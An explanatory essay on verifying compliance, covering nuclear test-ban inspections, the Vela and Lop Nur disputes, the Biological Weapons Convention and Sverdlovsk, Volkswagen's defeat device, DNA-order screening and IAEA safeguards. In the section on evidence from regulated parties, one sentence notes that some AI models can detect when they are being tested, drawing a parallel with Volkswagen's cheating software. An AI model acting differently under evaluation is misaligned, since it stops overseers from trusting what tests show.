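A follow-up inspection can turn a weak alarm into a strong finding. If inspectors visit all 1,094 sites, recognise 90 per cent of the explosions and mistake 1 per cent of the earthquakes for explosions, they will report about 86 real explosions and 10 false ones, so about 90 per cent of the explosions they report will be real. This requires more than a thousand visits and still misses nine or ten real explosions. The improvement depends on the inspectors making different mistakes from the seismometers. Radioactive debris in a drill core provides new evidence, while a second seismometer next to the first adds very little because the same unusual rock misleads both.

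Whether a 9 per cent chance justifies action depends on how much harm each kind of mistake would do. Let p be the probability that a violation has occurred, M the harm from ignoring a real one and F the harm from acting on a false one. Acting does less expected harm when p × M is greater than (1 − p) × F, or equivalently when p is greater than F/(F + M). A government that considers a missed test 19 times as bad as a false accusation should therefore act above 5 per cent, while one that considers them equally bad should wait for 50 per cent. Both could accept the same seismic analysis and still disagree about what to do. The threshold also depends on the action, since wrongly sending an inspector does far less harm than wrongly abandoning a treaty.

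### Three inspections or seven

The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union ran into this problem when they tried to ban all nuclear tests. In the summer of 1958 their experts met in Geneva and recommended a network of 160 to 170 land-based control posts. They thought it would identify 90 per cent of the earthquakes as strong as a 5-kiloton explosion. Inspectors would have to look into the rest, which the Soviet side put at 20 a year and the American side at 100. The Western governments wanted every suspicious event to lead to an inspection, while Moscow wanted a commission to decide each case and each of its members to have a veto.

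The American estimates then became much more pessimistic. Carl Romney, a seismologist for the US Air Force, told Congress in 1959 that between 100 and 500 earthquakes a year in the Soviet Union and China would be indistinguishable from 5-kiloton explosions. Richards and Zavales note that the true number turned out to be about zero. Romney had counted too many earthquakes, underestimated what a network could detect and misjudged how strongly an explosion shakes the ground. Around the same time, Albert Latter of RAND calculated that a bomb set off in a large enough cavity might produce a signal up to 300 times weaker. An official panel thought the cavity would reduce the apparent yield about tenfold.

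Moscow would not accept hundreds of inspections a year, so the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, suggested a fixed annual quota. The Soviet negotiators liked the idea but refused to tie the quota to the number of unidentified events. Villard reported in April 1959, in *Telegram Supnu 401 From Geneva*, that they called the quota's size a political decision. Washington was wary and predicted constant pressure to lower the quota until it no longer deterred anyone, according to a draft reply to Macmillan in Herter's *Memorandum From Herter to Eisenhower*.

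In 1960 the United States nevertheless proposed a quota of about twenty inspections a year in the Soviet Union. Seismologists could estimate the number of events, but someone still had to choose what percentage to inspect, and historians disagree about the reasoning behind the figure. Richards and Zavales describe it as 30 per cent of the expected unidentified events, while Burr and Montford (2003), in *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963*, call it a 20 per cent sample.

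In 1962, better data led American researchers to cut their estimate of shallow Soviet earthquakes above magnitude 4.75 from about 100 a year to 40. They expected only 10 to 15 events of that size to remain unidentified. The United States lowered its demand to between eight and ten inspections, and in February 1963 to seven. The Soviet Union had offered three in August 1960 and withdrawn the offer in November 1961, according to a chronology in Time. Nikita Khrushchev offered two or three in December 1962.

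Records of the January 1963 talks show how loosely the inspection figures were connected to seismology. In the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation, January 16, among Foster, Fedorenko, and Tsarapkin*, the Soviet delegate Nikolai Fedorenko asks how the number of seismic stations would affect the number of inspections. William Foster, the chief American negotiator, doubts that an exact relationship exists and says political judgments also matter. Fedorenko replies that the earlier figure had no foundation, since the United States has halved its demand. This was partly unfair, because Washington needed fewer inspections once the estimated number of suspicious events had fallen. But the lower estimate does not explain why it needed seven in particular.

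Six days later, according to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation, January 22, among U.S.S.R., U.K., and U.S. Interlocutors*, Foster called the right number of inspections an unknown "x" that the two sides might work out once they had agreed on procedures. His Soviet counterpart, Semyon Tsarapkin, replied that for Moscow there was no "x". He said it had offered two or three inspections to help the American government with its domestic difficulties, and considered them enough to deter cheating.

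To compare what each number of inspections would have achieved, suppose that 15 events a year stay unidentified, that some of them are secret tests, and that inspectors choose sites at random and recognise any test they visit.

| Inspections a year | Chance of catching a single secret test | Chance of catching at least one of three |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 20% | 52% |
| 5 | 33% | 74% |
| 7 | 47% | 88% |
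| 10 | 67% | 98% |

Three inspections seem reasonable to a government that expects a cheater to need several tests and to fear being caught even once. If a single test could bring a decisive advantage, even seven seem too few. In the earlier deterrence example, where the penalty was four times the gain, the probability of detection multiplied by the probability of a response had to exceed 20 per cent. Against a single test, three inspections only just reach that level, and only if a response is certain. With seven, a response in 43 per cent of cases would be enough. In practice, inspectors would also use intelligence to choose their sites, and a cheater might use a cavity, so nobody could have calculated the true odds. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) describes each number of inspections as a political judgment about how much remaining uncertainty a government should accept.

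Foster had a more practical objection to three inspections a year. Washington would have to save one until almost the end of the year, because a cheater could test safely once the quota had run out. That would leave two for the other months.

Moscow's main worry about inspections was what the inspectors would see. Khrushchev wrote in his memoirs, quoted by Burr and Montford, that inspectors "would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position". He also seems to have thought he had already met the American demand. The State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation Between Secretary of State Rusk and the Editor* records a Soviet official's claim that Khrushchev was convinced three inspections would satisfy Washington. American diplomats had instructions to deny that the United States had ever meant to give that impression.

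Some American officials looked for a way around the dispute over the number of inspections. In his 1963 *Memorandum From the President's Special Assistant for Science and Technology*, Wiesner told President Kennedy that about three quarters of Soviet earthquakes happened in Kamchatka and the Kurile Islands, where there was little for a spy to see. He suggested that Washington could accept three inspections for the whole country and add two for the Kuriles alone, which he thought would deter cheating about as well as a quota of five. The plan used seismology to put the extra inspections where they would resolve the most doubt and reveal the fewest secrets. But whether five was enough remained a political question. Kennedy was willing to consider six or even five, and the Soviet side did not change its position.

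An agreement on the number of inspections might not have saved the comprehensive ban. The two sides had not agreed on how inspections would work, the American military wanted to keep testing, and Richards and Zavales doubt that the Senate would have given its consent. The treaty of August 1963 banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but not underground, where verification would have required inspectors. It contains no provisions for verification, and its parties relied on national technical means (their own satellites, seismometers and other remote sensors). Over the next three decades, six countries carried out more than 1,500 underground tests.

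### The flash of September 1979

The American Vela satellites were among those national technical means. A nuclear explosion in the atmosphere gives off a double flash because its shock wave briefly hides the fireball. On 22 September 1979, an ageing Vela satellite recorded what looked like such a flash over or near the South Atlantic. No country claimed a test, and suspicion fell on South Africa and Israel.

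American officials could not agree on what the satellite had recorded. In October a CIA-sponsored panel of scientists found the signals "consistent with detection of a nuclear explosion in the atmosphere", according to documents published by the National Security Archive (2016). A second panel, which the White House convened under the engineer Jack Ruina, thought a nuclear test unlikely. It suggested that a small meteoroid might have hit the satellite and thrown off debris that reflected sunlight. The CIA put the probability of a test at "90% plus", according to the Wilson Center's account of a later conference on the incident.

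Base rates help explain how competent people could disagree so widely. Suppose a meteoroid produces a convincing double flash once in ten years, and some country secretly tests a bomb in the atmosphere equally often. After a flash, both explanations are equally likely, even though the satellite almost never gives a false alarm. If a separate signal is nine times as likely after a bomb as after a meteoroid strike, detecting it raises the probability of a test from 50 to 90 per cent.

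The Naval Research Laboratory looked for such evidence in underwater sound recordings. Berman (2019), who was the laboratory's director of research at the time, recalls in *The VELA Incident* that Frank Press, the president's science adviser, asked him to the White House. Jack Varona, a senior official at the Defense Intelligence Agency, thought the recordings pointed to a nuclear explosion at sea and called the White House panel's report a "whitewash, due to political considerations".

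The Carter administration had a motive for doubt, because finding that South Africa or Israel had tested a bomb would have created strong pressure to punish that country. That doesn't prove the panel was dishonest. A panel may ask for stronger evidence because a mistaken accusation would do great harm, and outsiders can't easily distinguish this caution from a wish to avoid an unwelcome finding. The 1963 treaty had no inspectorate or council to which another government could have taken the question. The American agencies never reached a consensus, and the Ruina panel's view became the White House's semi-official position.

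### The network of 1996

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 bans all nuclear explosions, including underground ones, and provides for an international monitoring network more advanced than anything available to the negotiators of 1958.

| Sensor type | Planned stations | What it records |
|---|---|---|
| Seismic | 170 | Waves through the ground |
| Hydroacoustic | 11 | Sound in the oceans |
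| Infrasound | 60 | Very low-pitched sound in the air |
| Radionuclide | 80, supported by 16 laboratories | Radioactive particles and gases |

Fifty of the seismic stations send data to Vienna continuously, and the other 120 send records on request. The radionuclide stations are the ones that can show an explosion was nuclear, because a bomb leaves a different mix of radioactive substances in the air than a reactor accident like Chernobyl. In February 2026, the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO, 2026) counted 307 certified facilities out of a planned 337.

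The network detected all six of North Korea's nuclear tests between 2006 and 2017, including the first, which had a yield of less than a kiloton and took place when many stations were not yet in place. About two weeks after that test, a station at Yellowknife in Canada picked up radioactive xenon from it. After the test of February 2013, the gas reached a station at Takasaki in Japan only after 55 days, and the other four tests left no clear radioactive trace in the network. North Korea announced each test itself, so no one had to decide from the seismic data alone whether the explosion was nuclear. A smaller test that the state denied would be harder to judge.

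For such cases the treaty provides on-site inspection, replacing the quota of the 1960s with a vote. Any member may request an inspection. An executive council of 51 members then has 96 hours to decide whether the suspicion justifies one. If at least 30 of them approve, the inspection goes ahead, and the inspected state cannot refuse. Inspectors may search an area of up to 1,000 square kilometres, no more than 50 kilometres across.

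But the council does not exist yet, because the treaty enters into force only when 44 listed states have ratified it, and nine have not. The United States and China have signed but not ratified it, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. Until the treaty enters into force, the network can collect data and the organisation can distribute them, but nobody can demand access to a suspicious site under the treaty.

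### Lop Nur, 22 June 2020

This gap became important on 6 February 2026, when Thomas DiNanno, the American under secretary of state for arms control, accused China of carrying out a secret nuclear test on 22 June 2020. China denied it. The same day, Robert Floyd, the head of the CTBTO, said its stations had detected nothing consistent with a nuclear test explosion on the date of the alleged test.

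On 17 February Christopher Yeaw, an American assistant secretary of state, said that a station in Kazakhstan, about 450 miles (720 kilometres) from China's test site at Lop Nur, had recorded an event of magnitude 2.75. He saw "very little possibility that it is anything other than an explosion, a singular explosion", according to WBHM's *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test*.

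Floyd then issued a second statement, saying that the network had detected two very small seismic events, 12 seconds apart, at 9:18 a.m. Universal Time. The network can identify explosions equivalent to about 500 tonnes of TNT or more, and these events were far below that level. The CTBTO therefore could not assess their cause with confidence from these data alone.

*Allegations of a Chinese Nuclear Test* (2026), from JIIA, a Japanese foreign policy institute, compares the two statements. They are compatible, but many readers probably took the first to mean that nothing had happened, while the second makes clear that the network had recorded something too small to classify. For events that small, failing to identify a test is very weak evidence that none took place.

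A rough calculation shows how small the events were. Richards and Zavales give separate formulas relating magnitude to yield for explosions in Nevada and at the main Soviet test site. For magnitude 2.75, the formulas give about 36 and 5 tonnes of TNT, respectively. Both formulas describe much larger explosions, so these yields are loose extrapolations. If a cavity had reduced the apparent yield tenfold, the real explosion could have been between about 50 and 360 tonnes, still below the 500-tonne level.

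The published locations do not fit the American account well. They are about 60 kilometres from each other and, according to JIIA, well over 100 kilometres from the Lop Nur site, although locations for such faint signals can be far off. *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China's Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that a search of several geological databases found no seismic event at the site that day. This is weak evidence too, because public databases can easily miss an event this small. In *An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020*, Kitov (2026) lists three possibilities: a test below the network's threshold, a test that the data centre missed, and no test. He re-examined the recordings using waveform cross-correlation, which searches for faint signals by comparing a record with those of earlier events.

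Neither government is a neutral judge. DiNanno made his accusation right after mentioning President Trump's announcement on American nuclear testing. *Alleged Violation of Nuclear Tests Moratorium by China*, from the Polish research institute PISM, reports that China called the charge a pretext for the United States to resume its own tests. But in 2020 the State Department had complained that China was blocking the CTBTO's access to data from seismic sensors in China. The American government may hold secret evidence that would settle the question, but outsiders can't assess it.

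The public record proves neither the American charge nor China's innocence. An inspection soon after the event might have resolved the matter, although the two published locations are too far apart for a single inspection area. By 2026 the short-lived radioactive gases that inspectors look for would have decayed. Both governments have also helped keep the inspection procedure out of force by not ratifying the treaty.

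### Would better sensors settle it?

The history of seismology gives real support to the view that these were all failures of instruments and that better sensors would settle the arguments. By the late 1960s, monitoring had reached the standard that Washington had wanted in 1963. Richards and Zavales cite a later analysis of events above magnitude 4.5. Seismologists could identify 90 per cent of them as earthquakes because they were too deep or too far out at sea to be tests, and could classify the rest by comparing surface waves with waves that travel through the deep Earth. If negotiators had known this in 1963, almost no events above magnitude 4.75 would have needed inspection, and three inspections would have been plenty.

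Yet the improvement did not bring a comprehensive treaty for almost thirty years, because the nuclear powers wanted to keep testing. *Trust, but P(verify)* (Panda and McKeon, 2026) accepts that technical limits have constrained nuclear verification but argues that the main obstacles have been political.

As sensors improve, governments also argue about weaker signals. They argued about events of magnitude 4.75 in the early 1960s and about one of magnitude 2.75 in 2026, with ground motion about a hundred times smaller. Small earthquakes are much more common than large ones, while secret tests presumably are not, so the share of detected events that are secret tests (the base rate) falls as the network becomes more sensitive. If it falls from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000, the false alarm rate has to fall from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent to keep 9 per cent of alarms correct.

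Some improvements also make access harder to negotiate. Daley argues that better analysis helps inspectors find violations but also helps them infer secrets unrelated to the treaty. A Soviet leader who feared that inspectors would notice his country's weakness had more reason to fear skilled inspectors.

Unless sensors can settle what happened, someone has to decide how much doubt is acceptable, and scientists have no special authority on that question. Richards and Zavales find technical and political judgments already confused in the American panel that studied a test ban in early 1958. The panel had no diplomats or political scientists, yet it judged the political advantages of a ban as well as the range of the seismometers. Critics could then attack its political conclusions by pointing to gaps in its technical work.

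Robert McNamara, Kennedy's defence secretary, thought that having no treaty was a greater risk than undetected cheating. Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Seismologists could estimate how many small tests might escape detection under a ban, but they could not say whether that would be worse than many more countries testing openly.

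## What happens to rules that cannot be checked?

The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) provides governments with far less evidence about compliance than they have under a nuclear test ban, where they can consult seismic records. The treaty, which opened for signature in 1972 and entered into force in 1975, bans the development, production and stockpiling of germs and toxins as weapons. It has no inspectorate or monitoring network. Members are supposed to exchange annual reports covering subjects such as high-security laboratories and vaccine plants, but many don't file them, and nobody checks the reports that are filed. A state that suspects another of a violation may consult it or complain to the United Nations Security Council, where a veto can block action.

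Even inspectors would have trouble telling defensive work from offensive work, because the treaty lets a laboratory grow anthrax to develop a vaccine, and developing an anthrax weapon also requires growing it.

### A programme that grew after the signature

The Soviet Union signed the treaty in 1972 but, unlike the United States, kept its biological weapons programme and secretly expanded it for decades, according to an Infection Control Today article on later genetic work. By 1974 the government had created Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation whose institutes did weapons research under cover of medicine and agriculture. At its height the whole programme employed tens of thousands of people.

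Some former participants have said they assumed the Americans were cheating too. They were wrong, but the treaty gave them no way to find out. A rule without checks can therefore fail both to expose violators and to reassure suspicious governments that others are complying. That reassurance would remove one reason to violate the rule.

Outsiders learned little about Biopreparat until Vladimir Pasechnik, one of its institute directors, defected to Britain in 1989, although an accident in 1979 had given them a clue.

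### Sverdlovsk, April 1979

In April and May 1979, people in Sverdlovsk, a city of 1.2 million about 1,400 kilometres east of Moscow, began to die of anthrax. The disease mainly affects grazing animals. People can catch it through the skin, by eating infected meat or, most dangerously, by breathing in the spores.

Scientific American's *Time to Worry about Anthrax Again* reports that the military did not tell even the local health authorities what they were dealing with, and suggests that doctors could have saved more lives if they had known. Officials warned the public about uninspected meat, and they burned meat at checkpoints on the roads from the south. Fire brigades also washed walls and trees in the worst-hit district, which is hard to explain as a precaution against bad meat.

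News reached the West within months. In 1980 American officials blamed a leak from a military laboratory, while articles in Soviet journals blamed infected livestock. The American case was weak at first. Documents published by the National Security Archive show that Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who reviewed the intelligence, doubted the American account because it relied mostly on second-hand reports from Soviet doctors. An American professor who had been living in Sverdlovsk that April said he had noticed nothing unusual.

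In 1988 two Soviet physicians presented a detailed version of the meat story in the United States. They described 96 cases, 79 intestinal and 17 of the skin, with 64 deaths. Meselson and several colleagues found the account plausible but wanted more evidence, and he kept asking for permission to visit. He got it in 1992, after the Soviet Union collapsed.

By then the KGB, the Soviet security service, had confiscated the hospital and public health records. For *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979*, Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues (1994) instead obtained a list of 68 dead that the Russian government had used to compensate families. They also read the names on gravestones, interviewed relatives and survivors, and used notes that pathologists had kept from 42 autopsies. The autopsies indicated that the victims had inhaled the spores.

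The team collected data on 77 patients, 66 of whom had died. They knew both the home and the workplace for 66 of the 77, and mapped where each had probably been during the day in the first week of April. Fifty-seven of these locations fell in a strip about 4 kilometres long, running from the military microbiology facility, Compound 19, to the city's southern edge. Bad meat would more likely have produced clusters around shops and households. Livestock had also died of anthrax in six villages along the same line beyond the city, one of them 50 kilometres from the compound.

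Five men who lived and worked outside the strip helped to establish the date. All had attended reserve classes that began on Monday 2 April at a neighbouring army base. The first recorded patient fell ill on 4 April. Between those dates, records from the city's airport show the wind blowing along the line of cases only on 2 April. During the rest of the month, it blew from that direction in fewer than 2 per cent of readings. Meselson and his colleagues concluded that an aerosol of anthrax had escaped from the compound on 2 April.

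Boris Yeltsin had been the region's Communist Party chief in 1979. In May 1992, as Russia's president, he had already said that the KGB admitted military work was the cause, but the head of his own disarmament committee then cast doubt on this. The map and the wind records mattered because they did not depend on Russian officials' conflicting accounts.

How the spores got out is less certain. Kanatjan Alibekov, Biopreparat's former second-in-command, told PBS Frontline that workers had forgotten to replace a filter in an exhaust system. He thought hundreds of thousands of people could have died if the wind had blown towards the city centre, though this is only his estimate.

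Fallout from Chernobyl reached air filters in Sweden, but the known anthrax cases occurred within about 50 kilometres of the source, deep inside the Soviet Union. Foreign governments had no samples and no right to collect any, so it took thirteen years and a change of regime to establish the facts.

Even then, the leak alone did not prove a violation. Officials at Compound 19 said they had been developing a better vaccine, which the treaty would allow. The argument that they were making weapons rests on the scale of the release and the testimony of people such as Alibekov. The United States, Britain and Russia began a joint process to bring Russia into full compliance, but Western inspectors had still not entered the compound when PBS Frontline described the case.

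### The protocol of 2001

The revelations about the Soviet programme gave governments a reason to add checks to the treaty. From 1995 an Ad Hoc Group of the treaty's members negotiated a protocol. By the spring of 2001 the group's Hungarian chairman, Tibor Tóth, had turned a 343-page draft full of disputed passages into a 218-page compromise.

Under the protocol's main provisions, states would declare certain facilities, inspectors would visit some of them, and a state that suspected a violation could ask for an investigation. The designers wanted a government considering a weapons programme to be less sure it could hide one, though they did not expect inspectors to find every secret laboratory.

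*The US Statement at the Fifth Review Conference*, by Pearson, Dando and Sims, reports that when the group met in July 2001, more than 50 of the roughly 55 states taking part supported Tóth's text as the basis for a final deal. Some of them may have risked little by doing so, since everyone expected the United States to reject it. The Acronym Institute reported that some delegates suspected others of trying to score political points before the rejection came.

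On 25 July the American negotiator, Donald Mahley, told the group that the United States could not accept the text and that no amendment would fix it. The United States would not endorse further talks on the same lines either, as Whitehair and Brugger reported for the Arms Control Association. The group worked by consensus, so the American refusal ended the negotiation.

#### Could inspectors recognise a weapons programme?

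Mahley (2001), in *Mahley Statement on Biological Weapons Protocol*, said that the United States alone had thousands of relevant facilities, perhaps tens of thousands, and that the list kept changing. He argued that the ban on chemical weapons is easier to inspect because making the main ingredients requires a limited number of plants with recognisable equipment, so an undeclared plant of that kind is suspicious in itself. Almost any biological facility of some size could be used for weapons work, so failure to declare one does not show that it is being used that way.

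States would therefore declare a nearly random selection of facilities, and inspectors would visit a random selection of those. Most visits would also be to countries with large biotechnology industries, and those countries were the least likely to cheat.

Suppose, for example, that a country has 10,000 relevant facilities, declares 500 of them and receives 50 inspection visits a year, and that a secret weapons programme is equally likely to be in any facility. Inspectors then have a 0.5 per cent chance each year of visiting the right one. If they recognise a weapons programme half the time, the chance of detection is 0.25 per cent. In the earlier deterrence example, violating stopped being worthwhile only when the chance of detection and punishment exceeded 20 per cent, which is 80 times higher.

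The calculation leaves out the investigations, which would not be random. An outbreak, a defector or a satellite picture can point to a particular site. If other governments obtained such a lead in 30 per cent of cases, and investigators could confirm half of those leads, the chance of detection would be 15 per cent. That is still below the threshold, but it is 60 times the chance from the visits alone. A penalty of six times the gain, instead of four, would lower the threshold to about 14 per cent.

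Sverdlovsk is the best evidence for that part of the protocol. Meselson's team reached its conclusion without entering Compound 19, using addresses, graves and weather records. Investigators with the right to visit in April 1979 would also have had the hospital records and the patients. They might not have been able to tell whether the work inside was defensive, but they could have disproved the claim that contaminated meat caused the outbreak within weeks. The Soviet government would then have had to explain why a vaccine laboratory had released enough anthrax to kill sheep 50 kilometres away.

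Mahley also argued against proposals for stronger inspection, saying that American officials had studied the most intrusive inspections physically possible and concluded that even those would not yield useful, accurate or complete information. This objection is serious for research laboratories, where the difference between offensive and defensive work may lie in the staff's plans. It is weaker for large-scale production, because no vaccine programme needs tonnes of anthrax, and the treaty bans quantities as well as types of agent that have no peaceful justification.

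#### What would the inspectors see?

The United States had the largest declared biodefence programme of any country in the talks, so it had the most to reveal. Describing what a country can detect or vaccinate against also shows what it cannot. Mahley said that if the protocol exempted much of this work from declaration, a cheater could use the same exemptions to hide violations, but that requiring countries to declare all of it would put real secrets at unacceptable risk.

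Companies had a similar worry about inspections, because a factory's capacity reveals how large a market its owner expects, and the arrangement of its equipment may be valuable to a competitor. The draft allowed managers to withhold some things from inspectors, but Mahley pointed out that doing so could look like guilt, and that clearing up a false accusation might require revealing the secret.

Inspectors could see too little to catch a cheater and still see too much for an honest company, because they can observe tanks and pipes but not what the owner intends to do with them. How much the inspections would have exposed remains uncertain. The chemical weapons treaty, which the United States had accepted, already allowed inspections of commercial plants, with rules to protect trade secrets.

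James Leonard, a former American disarmament ambassador, told a House subcommittee that the protocol was plainly imperfect but that finishing it would make the country safer. His remark appears alongside Mahley's testimony, *The Biological Weapons Convention* (2001). Mahley asked whether the protocol could verify compliance, and the routine visits clearly failed that test. Leonard asked instead whether the country would be better off with the protocol than without it. By that standard, the investigations alone might have justified the text, because without it there would be no right to investigate.

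The protocol might have failed anyway. Some states wanted it to end exporting countries' separate controls on sales of biological equipment, and one delegation wanted to delete its protection of trade secrets. Western governments would have struggled to accept either. Mahley promised new American ideas, but the members did not agree on a binding verification system in the following two decades.

In autumn 2001, letters containing anthrax infected 22 people in the United States and killed five. The FBI later concluded that the sender was a scientist at the US Army's biodefence laboratory, which does work the treaty permits. But a panel of the National Academy of Sciences found that the genetic evidence alone could not prove where the spores came from.

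### The talks in 2026

The members put verification back on the agenda in 2022, when they set up a working group to strengthen the treaty. The group has to agree by consensus on seven subjects, including compliance and verification.

The BWC Working Group's *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025) recommends a further working group rather than an inspectorate. The new group would study declarations, on-site and off-site checks, investigations and perhaps a permanent organisation. It would also decide by consensus and report to the review conference after next, due in 2032. The treaty's present secretariat has four full-time posts, one of them temporary, and the draft would raise this to seven.

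The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) working group failed to adopt a report in December 2025, according to Richard Guthrie's CBW Events bulletin *Closure of WG7, some reflections* (2025), and met again in February and August 2026. Iran and Russia had been the main objectors at recent sessions. In August the United States raised questions about the phrase "legally-binding" in the text on verification, according to Guthrie's *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026). The phrase bears on the issue over which the 2001 talks broke down.

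By the end of the session, delegates had provisionally agreed on 93.5 per cent of the text, including most of the passages on what the new group would discuss. But no state is bound by any part until all of them accept the whole. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian diplomat who presided over the 2022 conference, warned that without a deal "the whole process risks imploding", according to CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026). The last session is scheduled for 7 to 11 December 2026. Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) identifies export controls as the most deeply contested subject, as they were 25 years ago.

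Guthrie also makes the best case for the treaty as it stands. Biological weapons have not spread in the way many people feared in the 1970s, and he gives the treaty much of the credit. It probably deserves some. Most governments do not want such weapons, and a clear ban makes it harder for an ambitious general or minister to propose them. But germs can also infect the side that uses them, so states might have held back anyway. And nobody can be sure how well the members have complied, since the only evidence for most of them is what they say themselves.

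### Volkswagen: passing the test

A regulator can have legal powers, a laboratory and a precise limit and still struggle to check whether companies comply. In the United States, carmakers need a certificate from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) that a model meets the limits on exhaust gases before they can sell it. For diesel cars sold from 2009, the limit on nitrogen oxides, which irritate the lungs and help to form smog, was 0.07 grams per mile. In the laboratory test, the car ran on rollers and followed a published pattern of speeds. Manufacturers did most of the testing themselves and submitted the results to the EPA, which repeated a sample of the tests.

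A published test is fair because every company faces the same one, but it is also easy to recognise. Volkswagen's engine software used signals such as steering wheel position, speed and running time to detect when the car was being tested. It turned the emission controls fully on during the test and turned them down on the road.

The discovery began when the International Council on Clean Transportation, a non-profit research group, set out to show European governments that diesels built for the stricter American rules ran cleanly. It commissioned engineers at West Virginia University, who put portable measuring equipment in three cars and drove them on city streets, hill roads and motorways in California. They reported the results in May 2014.

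| Car | On-road nitrogen oxides, compared with the legal limit |
|---|---|
| Volkswagen Jetta | 15 to 35 times the limit |
| Volkswagen Passat | 5 to 20 times the limit |
| BMW X5 | Generally at or below the limit |

The two Volkswagens had met the emissions limit when tested on rollers in the Californian regulator's laboratory. The BMW's results showed that neither the road equipment nor diesel technology in general explained the gap between the laboratory and road results.

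The engineers who measured the excess could not compel anyone to account for it, but the EPA and the California Air Resources Board could. Volkswagen first blamed technical faults and unusual driving conditions, and in December 2014 it began a recall that was supposed to fix the problem. California's regulators tested repaired cars from May 2015, found that emissions were still far too high and kept asking why. The two agencies then said they would not approve the company's 2016 diesel models without an explanation. On 3 September 2015 Volkswagen admitted that it had installed the software. Two weeks later the EPA issued a formal notice of violation covering about 482,000 cars and alleging emissions of up to 40 times the limit. Volkswagen soon acknowledged that about 11 million vehicles worldwide contained the software.

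In June 2016 the company agreed to spend up to 14.7 billion dollars to buy back cars, compensate owners and reduce pollution. In January 2017 it agreed to plead guilty to three criminal charges and pay another 4.3 billion dollars in penalties. The plea agreement came two years and eight months after the engineers reported their results, and more than eight years after the first cars went on sale.

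European regulators had similar measurements earlier. In 2011 the European Commission's own research centre reported that diesel cars emitted several times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides on the road. European law already banned software of this kind, but national authorities, several of them in countries with large car industries, approved the cars, and none pursued the discrepancy as the Californians later did. Besides road tests, the American agencies had the power to keep new models off the market and were willing to use it.

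### Evidence from the regulated party

Regulators often rely on the companies they regulate for evidence of compliance, because the companies own the equipment, employ the specialists and can measure every day. No agency could afford to test every engine or sample every tank. But relying on companies works only if regulators can tell a violator's evidence from an honest company's.

Suppose a regulator believes that 10 per cent of carmakers cheat. If honest cars pass a laboratory test 99 per cent of the time, and cheating cars detect the test and pass just as often, the chance that a maker is cheating stays at 10 per cent however many tests its cars pass. Now suppose that honest cars pass a road test 95 per cent of the time and cheating cars 10 per cent. A pass lowers the chance of cheating to about 1 per cent, and a failure raises it to 67 per cent. The road test fails more honest cars, but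 it is far more useful because cheating carmakers cannot prepare for it.

A regulator can get this benefit without collecting everything itself. It can check a random sample of a company's reports, compare them with records that somebody else keeps, and punish a false report more heavily than an honest admission. Unpredictable tests also help. The European Union added road tests to its approval procedure from 2017, and their varying routes and traffic are harder for car software to recognise than a fixed test cycle. Some AI models can also detect when they are being tested.

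None of these remedies works on what a regulated party leaves out. Auditors check a laboratory against its declaration, which they cannot do if the laboratory was never declared. Nuclear inspectors encountered this weakness in Iraq. Finding a secret laboratory takes outside evidence, such as Pasechnik's testimony or a line of graves in Sverdlovsk.

### Who checks orders for synthetic DNA?

Private companies now help keep dangerous germs from people who might misuse them. Researchers order custom-made DNA from these companies online, mostly for ordinary medical and industrial work. A company that screens its orders compares each requested sequence with those of known pathogens and toxins, and checks that the customer is a real person or institution with a plausible use for it. If something looks worrying, a specialist reviews the order, and the company may ask for more information, refuse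 the sale or alert the authorities.

Dangerous orders are presumably very rare, so most customers whose orders are flagged will be legitimate. Each review costs money and delays somebody's research, and a company that skips reviews can sell faster and more cheaply. Many large suppliers nevertheless screen voluntarily through an industry body, the International Gene Synthesis Consortium. Researchers testing these safeguards have found that they miss some orders that should be stopped.

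At the start of 2026, no law in the United States, Britain or the European Union required every supplier to screen every order.

- The United States used its research budget instead. A White House framework of 2024 told scientists with federal funding to buy only from suppliers that screen, and let suppliers vouch for themselves in a public statement. In May 2025 President Trump ordered a revised or new framework within 90 days, with screening that could be verified, but the deadline passed without one. Privately funded buyers were outside the framework.
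- Britain published guidance in October 2024 that asks suppliers to screen both orders and customers. It is voluntary.
- The European Commission proposed a legal duty in December 2025, as part of its Biotech Act. The proposal needs the approval of the European Parliament and the member states before it binds anyone.

A legal duty to screen orders would stop careless suppliers from undercutting careful ones, but a regulator would still need to know whether suppliers were complying. A supplier's own statement that it screens would not be proof. Unannounced test orders would give the regulator independent evidence. Testers would have legal protection, and suppliers that repeatedly failed would face a penalty.

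## How do nuclear safeguards combine the two?

Nuclear safeguards also start from the regulated party's own reports, but inspectors have long had the right to check them. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which entered into force in 1970, only the five permanent members of the Security Council may keep nuclear weapons. Every other party promises not to acquire them and to place all its nuclear material under safeguards, the measurements and inspections the IAEA uses to check that nobody diverts the material to weapons.

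In October 2026 the agency's director general, Rafael Grossi, told the Security Council that inspectors had spent more than 14,000 days in the field the year before and worked at over 1,400 facilities, according to Yeni Şafak's *IAEA urges Iran to grant nuclear inspectors immediate access*. That is an average of about ten days per facility.

### From a declaration to the Security Council

A state first declares its nuclear material and the design of the plants that hold it. Each operator keeps accounts of what arrives, what leaves and what is in stock, and the state reports these figures to the IAEA. Inspectors compare the reports with the operator's books, count and weigh containers, and send samples to laboratories.

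Between inspections, seals and cameras show whether anyone has moved or opened anything. If inspectors measure a container, seal it, and find the seal intact a year later, they don't need to measure it again. The International Atomic Energy Agency calls this "continuity of knowledge".

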